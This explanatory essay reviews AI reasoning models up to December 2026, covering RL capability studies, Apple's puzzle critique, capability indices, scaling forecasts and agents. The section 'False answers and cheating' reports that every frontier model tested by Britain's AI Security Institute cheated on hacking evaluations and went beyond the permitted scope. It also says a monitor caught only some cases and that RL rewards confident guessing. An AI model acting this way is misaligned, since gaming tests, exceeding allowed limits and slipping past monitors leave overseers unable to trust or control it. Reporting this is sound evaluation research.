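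Lucky guesses don't explain the base model's success. The team read the chains of thought behind its correct answers to the hardest grade-school problems it could solve, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25. They also found that the base model assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, although they checked this on only two problems. Distillation, by contrast, let a small model solve problems that its base model couldn't. If the finding holds generally, pre-training limits which problems a model can learn to solve through reinforcement learning.

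Even then, whether a model needs one attempt or a thousand matters a great deal in practice. When OpenAI raised o1-ioi's limit to 10,000 submissions per problem, the system scored 362.14, just above the gold threshold. It could therefore generate the programs it needed for gold, but it couldn't pick them out from the rest. o3 scored higher with only 50 submissions per problem.

Making a model more reliable at the kinds of steps it already knows can also bring new problems within reach. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chance of success falls exponentially with the length of a chain of reasoning. On a problem with 20 steps, a model that gets each step right 60% of the time succeeds about once in 27,000 attempts. At 95% per step, it succeeds 36% of the time.

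Later work also challenged the finding itself. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that a falling pass@256 can hide real gains. They had a 7-billion-weight model make eight attempts at each training problem. If even one attempt succeeds, the estimated success rate is at least 1/8, and 1 − (7/8)^256 is so close to 1 that more training on that problem can barely raise pass@256. The extra training can still make the model's solutions less varied, so that it loses rare solutions to other problems. Between the 5th and 20th passes through the training set, pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

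Chen and colleagues then followed the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during ordinary training, but a larger number of other problems stopped being solvable. When they trained only on problems with no successes in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. A refined version of this method gained ten points on AIME 2025, or three of its 30 problems, but less than half a point on each of three other tests. Failing all 256 attempts does not prove that a model cannot solve a problem, because a model that solves it once in a thousand attempts will fail all 256 about 77% of the time.

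The largest expansion came in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), by Cai, Fang and colleagues. They had a teacher model write solutions to 20 problems at or just beyond a small model's limit. They trained the small model on those solutions, then applied reinforcement learning to problems in a suitable range of difficulty. After three rounds, pass@256 averaged 9.8 points above the base models', whereas ordinary reinforcement learning had lowered it by 0.5. Because a teacher supplied the first solutions, this isn't a pure test of reinforcement learning. Cai and colleagues also cite work in which longer, carefully controlled training expanded what a model could solve without such a curriculum.

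So Yue and colleagues were right about the usual reinforcement learning method on small models, and their result held up when replicated. It doesn't hold for all reinforcement learning, and they left open whether more training would change it. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes a similar consensus that the training mostly sharpens what a model can already do but may produce new behaviour near the edge of its ability. All of these experiments used models much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

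A November 2026 experiment bears more directly on whether the reasoning was "general-purpose". In *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, Pang and Wang (2026) gave a 7-billion-parameter model the code for a function that turns one string of digits into another, along with one output, and asked for two different inputs that would produce that output. After reinforcement learning, the model solved about 90% of these problems, even with functions it had not seen, and it usually worked backwards through the code step by step.

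On three of four harder problem sets, the model worked backwards less than half the time and otherwise guessed whole strings, often until it ran out of tokens. Where input and output differed in length, accuracy fell to 6%. Adding problems with only one possible answer to the training mix nearly doubled the use of step-by-step working on the harder sets, even though the added problems were not clearly harder and looked less like the test. Whether a good method learned on one kind of problem carries over to another depends a lot on the mix of training problems.

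### Apple's puzzles

The best-known criticism of reasoning models came from Apple in June 2025. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on four puzzles that they could make gradually harder. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 5 disks need 31 and 8 need 255.

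On easy puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. Reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, but both kinds scored zero past a certain size. Two results suggested a more serious problem than a limit on how long the models could reason. As puzzles approached the size at which they failed, reasoning models began to write shorter chains of thought, even with plenty of their token budget left. Putting the solution method in the prompt didn't help, although the models then only had to carry it out.

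The reply that got the most attention came from Alex Lawsen, who credited the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) attributes the models' failures to flaws in the test, in which long solutions ran into output limits and some puzzles had no solution.

Critics were right that some of Apple's puzzles were impossible. In River Crossing, pairs of people must cross in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. Apple used a boat for three with the larger groups, which makes the puzzle unsolvable for more than five pairs. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, reran the puzzle with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on solvable cases only. With a boat for four, the model reliably got 100 pairs across. It had most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences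 of moves work. But the impossible puzzles don't explain the failures Apple also reported with three pairs, a case that can be solved in 11 moves.

Output limits explain less of the models' failure on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. At ten tokens a move, Apple's limit of 64,000 tokens would fit the solution for 12 disks but not for 13, and the models were failing at around 8. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues greatly reduced the output needed in each response by asking for only a few moves at a time, and Gemini still had trouble at about 8 disks.

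Small slips are a more likely cause. A model that makes each move correctly 99% of the time gets through 255 moves in only 8% of tries, while one at 99.9% succeeds in 77%. Such slips would look like a sudden collapse even if the model understood the puzzle. They can't fully explain the results, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet went wrong before move 50 with 12 disks but after move 100 with 10. Researchers were still using the Tower of Hanoi to study these errors in 2026, when *LEAD* gave models the best strategy and separated errors in choosing a move from errors in tracking the disks.

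Shojaee and colleagues found a real weakness in early 2025 models, which were unreliable at long, exact procedures. But they went too far in suggesting a "fundamental" barrier to general reasoning. They acknowledged that their puzzles tested only a narrow range of reasoning, and such a barrier is hard to reconcile with models that could master the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 in late 2026.

### False answers and cheating

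Hallucination, a language model's confident statement of something false, was one of the flaws Altman conceded in o1, and at first it got worse. On PersonQA, a set of questions about public figures, o1 hallucinated on 16% of questions and o3 on 33%, according to the system card, or safety report, that OpenAI published with o3 in April 2025. o3 also answered more questions correctly, 59% against 47%. OpenAI's explanation was that o3 made more claims, both correct and incorrect.

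Reinforcement learning may have encouraged models to guess. If a correct answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, a model scores at least as well by guessing as by declining to answer. OpenAI's IMO model, however, gave no answer to the sixth problem, which it couldn't solve. Wei called that an early sign of progress, but told Scientific American that ChatGPT still didn't reliably detect when it lacked an answer.

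By 2026 a different flaw was getting more attention. A model rewarded for passing a test can learn to cheat. Britain's AI Security Institute looked for cheating in its tests of hacking ability, counting any action that broke the rules or went outside the permitted scope. It had not prompted any model to cheat. An automated monitor checked the models' reasoning and actions, and the institute treats its counts as minimums because the monitor misses some cases. All five leading models cheated, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. When the models were asked about the cheating afterwards, their answers described it as wrong less than half the time.

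## Did progress speed up, and could it last? The evidence to December 2026

No single benchmark can show whether AI progress sped up after September 2024. Models tend to go from failing a test to nearly perfect scores within a couple of years, and after that their scores can barely rise. Two research groups have built measures that stay useful for longer.

Epoch AI's measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which puts scores from many benchmarks on one scale. It assumes that a model's expected score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's ability θ and the benchmark's difficulty b:

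expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

The constant *a* sets how sharply scores rise with ability. A model whose ability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the known scores, so it can place two models on the same scale even if they never took the same test. By convention, Claude 3.5 Sonnet is set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

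METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures time horizons instead. In METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), skilled people did a range of software and reasoning tasks against the clock, and AI models then tried the same tasks. The longer a task took people, the less often a model succeeded. If t is the time a person needs, the success rate is roughly

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

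where β sets how quickly success falls off and h is the time horizon. At t = h, the model succeeds half the time. The hours in a time horizon are the person's, so a model with a two-hour horizon may finish such a task in minutes.

In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* looked for a change of pace in four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each record, then mainly checked how well each predicted the next six months.

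Across the first three measures, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so the exact rate is uncertain. On WeirdML, a single straight line fitted best. That test gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and allows no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests developers had not aimed their recent reinforcement learning at such conditions. Epoch also had only a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a modest change.

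The three measures that sped up lean heavily on mathematics and programming, so they can't settle the dispute over how general the gains were.

Epoch AI updated the ECI comparison with data to 1 September 2026, and found that the best reasoning models had gained 14 points a year against 6 for ordinary ones. Taking just the first and last record-holder in each series gives nearly the same answer:

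| Series | First model | Last model | Gain | Years | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | o1-mini, September 2024: 136.64 | Claude Fable 5, June 2026: 162.48 | 25.84 | 1.74 | 14.9 |
| Ordinary | GPT-4, March 2023: 126.19 | GPT-4.5, February 2025: 137.63 | 11.44 | 1.96 | 5.8 |

Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability* that no scale of AI capability has equal units, as the Celsius scale does. Ten points near the top of the ECI may be a bigger or smaller improvement than ten points lower down, so the scores don't show that reasoning models improved exactly two and a half times as fast. For a rough sense of scale, Epoch AI put GPT-4 about 7 points above GPT-3.5 on an earlier version of the index, and Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, about 19 points above o1-preview.

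### Did o1 cause it?

In a separate analysis, Epoch AI also found that progress at the ECI frontier had sped up, by 90%, but dated the change to April 2024, five months before anyone outside OpenAI could use o1. That timing is awkward for Altman's claim that o1 began a new paradigm.

The ordinary models' scores support the same conclusion. Their highest score rose by only 0.3 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024. It rose by 11.1 points over the following year, to GPT-4.5, not far short of the reasoning models' pace. The scores have wide error margins (GPT-4's could be anywhere from about 121 to 130), so the contrast between the two years may be partly noise. Some of the later ordinary models also came out after o1 and could have learned from reasoning models' output. Even so, these numbers don't fit the view that progress was slow until o1 arrived.

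METR's time horizons fit Altman's forecast better, since Epoch AI dates a 40% acceleration in them to October 2024. Neither date is precise, because both measures have so few record-setting models.

A deeper problem is that, within a few months, developers began using more reinforcement learning after pre-training, using more compute for each answer, and having their models write out long chains of thought. Epoch AI acknowledges that its split between "reasoning" and "non-reasoning" models lumps these together. All three belong to the method OpenAI described in September 2024, so Altman can reasonably claim that the method mattered a great deal. The records can't show how much each one contributed, or that o1 itself set off the change. His forecast of steep improvement doesn't depend on either point, and it was right on the evidence so far.

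### Two forecasts of a slowdown

There were good reasons to doubt that the pace could last. In May 2025, Epoch AI argued that developers had been scaling up reinforcement learning from almost nothing. OpenAI had used about ten times as much compute for o3's reasoning training as for o1's, and released o3 four months after the full o1. Developers could not sustain that growth rate once reasoning training took a large share of all training compute.

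Epoch AI estimated that DeepSeek-R1's reinforcement learning had taken about 6 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, while the largest training runs of any kind had passed 10²⁶, some 170 times as many. A developer that started at R1's level and increased its reasoning training compute tenfold every three to five months would close that gap in roughly seven to eleven months, or by about 2026. After that, reasoning training could grow only as fast as total training compute, roughly fourfold a year.

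A tenfold increase in compute every four months comes to a thousandfold in a year. If accuracy rises with the logarithm of compute, as in OpenAI's o1 charts, slowing to fourfold a year would cut the pace of gains from added compute to one-fifth.

Epoch AI qualified the forecast, saying that developers might run short of suitable hard problems even sooner, or that better data and algorithms might keep progress going after compute growth slowed.

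In October 2025, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord went further in *How Well Does RL Scale?*. OpenAI's o1 charts had no numbers on their compute axes, but Ord worked out from the spacing that each axis covered a factor of about 100. A 100-fold increase in test-time compute raised the AIME score from roughly 20% to 80%, while the same increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. A later OpenAI chart showed that a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning compute, spanning o1 and o3, had raised the score from about 26% to 88%.

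Reinforcement learning therefore needed twice as many orders of magnitude as longer answers did for the same gain. Increasing it tenfold improved performance about as much as using three times as many tokens per answer. Ord found the same ratio between o1 and o3, and again between o3 and GPT-5. OpenAI's figures are consistent with this, since GPT-5 beat o3 while using 50–80% fewer output tokens, a two- to fivefold reduction.

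This had still been a bargain, because the bill started so small. Suppose pre-training costs 1 unit and reinforcement learning costs r. Total training cost is then 1 + r:

| RL compute, as a share of pre-training | Total training cost | Increase from the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | – |
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| 100% | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 1,000% | 11 | 5.5 times |

Each row brings roughly the same improvement as the one before. The first tenfold increase in reinforcement learning adds 9% to the total cost, the third multiplies it by 5.5, and each later one multiplies it by nearly ten.

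xAI had suggested in July 2025 that Grok 4 was already at the 100% row. Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were close behind and that one more jump might be possible, but that this would be "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling". Developers would then have to rely on longer chains of thought, which cost money every time someone uses the model.

The cost arithmetic is sound. The conversion rate between reinforcement learning and test-time compute is less certain, because the training half comes from one company's results on a single kind of mathematics exam. It also assumes that a unit of reinforcement learning will improve performance no more in 2027 than it did in 2024, although researchers spend much of their time trying to make reinforcement learning more efficient.

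There were some early signs of a ceiling. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (August 2025) noted that large increases in reinforcement learning had not produced any very large jumps. Greenblatt had thought models might reach eight-hour time horizons by then. Progress was good, perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, but models were still well short of eight hours.

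### What happened next

The ECI frontier rose faster after Ord's essay, rather than slowing down as expected. When the essay came out, GPT-5 Pro held the record at 150.29. Eight months later Claude Fable 5 reached 162.48, a rate of about 18 points a year, compared with about 13 over the year before the essay.

No model released between then and mid-August 2026 beat Fable 5 in Epoch AI's data. The best new model, Claude Opus 5, scored 161.59, while the trend line implied about 164.5 by mid-August. Nine weeks without a new record doesn't mean much, because the record also went unbroken for more than three months after o1.

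The most detailed evidence on 2026 comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. That earlier period includes the first year of reasoning models, so this acceleration comes on top of the one Epoch AI found.

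Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a central estimate of a 1.9-fold increase in the growth of Anthropic's in-house version of the ECI, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores understated what its models could do. Anthropic had METR withhold most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. A modest acceleration looks likely, and a doubling is plausible.

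Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, highlights another of METR's conclusions: it observed no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. The 2025 forecasts had led people to expect nearly the opposite.

Reinforcement learning could still have become as expensive to scale as Ord predicted while companies improved their models in other ways. His claim was about the cost of that one part of training, whereas the ECI measures the overall capability of the finished model. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain Anthropic's acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80% of it to AI helping with the research. If so, most of the recent speed-up came from better methods, a possibility that Epoch AI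 had allowed for in May 2025 but Ord's extrapolation left out.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why the methods must have improved even faster than the headline figure. Capability depends on training compute multiplied by how efficiently researchers use it. Suppose each normally accounts for half of the growth. If total growth doubles while compute keeps its old pace, efficiency has to improve three times as fast as before. Cotra estimates two to three times.

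Pre-training still mattered too. An OpenAI study by Wang and colleagues (2026), *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that models' ability to reason without writing out the steps closely tracks improvements in pre-training.

Companies could also have paid more. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that revenue at the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. A company growing that fast can afford to multiply its training bill by 5.5 once, but hardly every few months. Developers don't publish how much reinforcement learning their best models receive, so Ord's price estimate remains untested. Many readers inferred from it that progress would slow, but that had not happened by late 2026.

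### Agents

Altman had predicted that reasoning would lead to agents "relatively quickly". Six months later, in March 2025, METR wrote that AI agents could not reliably handle even fairly low-skill computer work, such as that of a remote executive assistant. It found that agents often had the knowledge for each step but had trouble stringing many steps together.

Reasoning training plausibly helps with that. A model that catches a mistake at step 12 can fix it, where an earlier model would have carried on and got the next thirty steps wrong. The time horizons are consistent with this explanation. Greenblatt put their doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025, which means the horizon grows by a factor of 3.3, 3.9 and 6.5 a year, respectively. But developers were also training models directly on programming and tool use, so reasoning can't account for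 all of the speedup.

By November 2026, the main difficulty in testing the models was finding long enough tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but models remained weaker at work that required judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

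OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates from real work that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Treated as a rough time horizon, the October figure means that agents succeeded about half the time on tasks that would take a person around two or three hours. Researchers presumably hand over the tasks they expect an agent to manage, so the success rate on all research tasks of that length would be lower.

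Success rates varied widely around that average. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but failed at 75% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. The second figure is a little surprising. A program can test whether such code works and how fast it runs, so reinforcement learning should suit this sort of task, but being easy to check evidently isn't enough for agents to do it well.

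These agents are still useful, and they arrived within about two years of Altman's remark. Some researchers were spending $23,000 a day on them, which a company would hardly tolerate if the agents did nothing of value.

Mathematics also shows how far AI has come. In September 2024, Terence Tao had to supply the key ideas when he tried o1 on research problems. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) describes how Alpöge found the proof with Claude. A computer has checked every step. The proof can't be credited to reasoning training alone, because an expert guided the approach and the system had two years of improvements of every kind over o1.

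### Reasoning becomes a standard feature

Reasoning models were a separate product for less than a year. At first, ChatGPT users had to choose between a slow model and a fast one for each question. GPT‑5 removed that need in August 2025 by combining a fast model, a reasoning model and a router that chose between them (OpenAI, *Introducing GPT‑5*, 2025). The router based its choice on the difficulty of the request, the tools it needed and any explicit instruction to think hard. OpenAI trained it partly on data about when users switched models themselves, and planned to merge everything into a single model later.

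GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o and o3 as the default in ChatGPT, and free users also got it. It reduced one of the flaws that o3 had made worse. When OpenAI removed the images from a set of questions about images, o3 still answered confidently 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5.

OpenAI had mostly retired the o1 models by then. It replaced o1 with o3 in ChatGPT's menu in April 2025, then withdrew o1-preview from its service for developers in July and o1-mini in October.

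The distinction between reasoning models and ordinary ones faded. For its 2026 analysis, Epoch AI counted every model released after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model. Longer thinking still made a large difference. GPT-5.5, from April 2026, scored 158.67 on the ECI, while GPT-5.5 Instant, which OpenAI released twelve days later for quick answers, scored 143.56. That gap is about a year of progress at the recent pace. GPT-5.5 Instant scored slightly higher than the full o1 (142.67).
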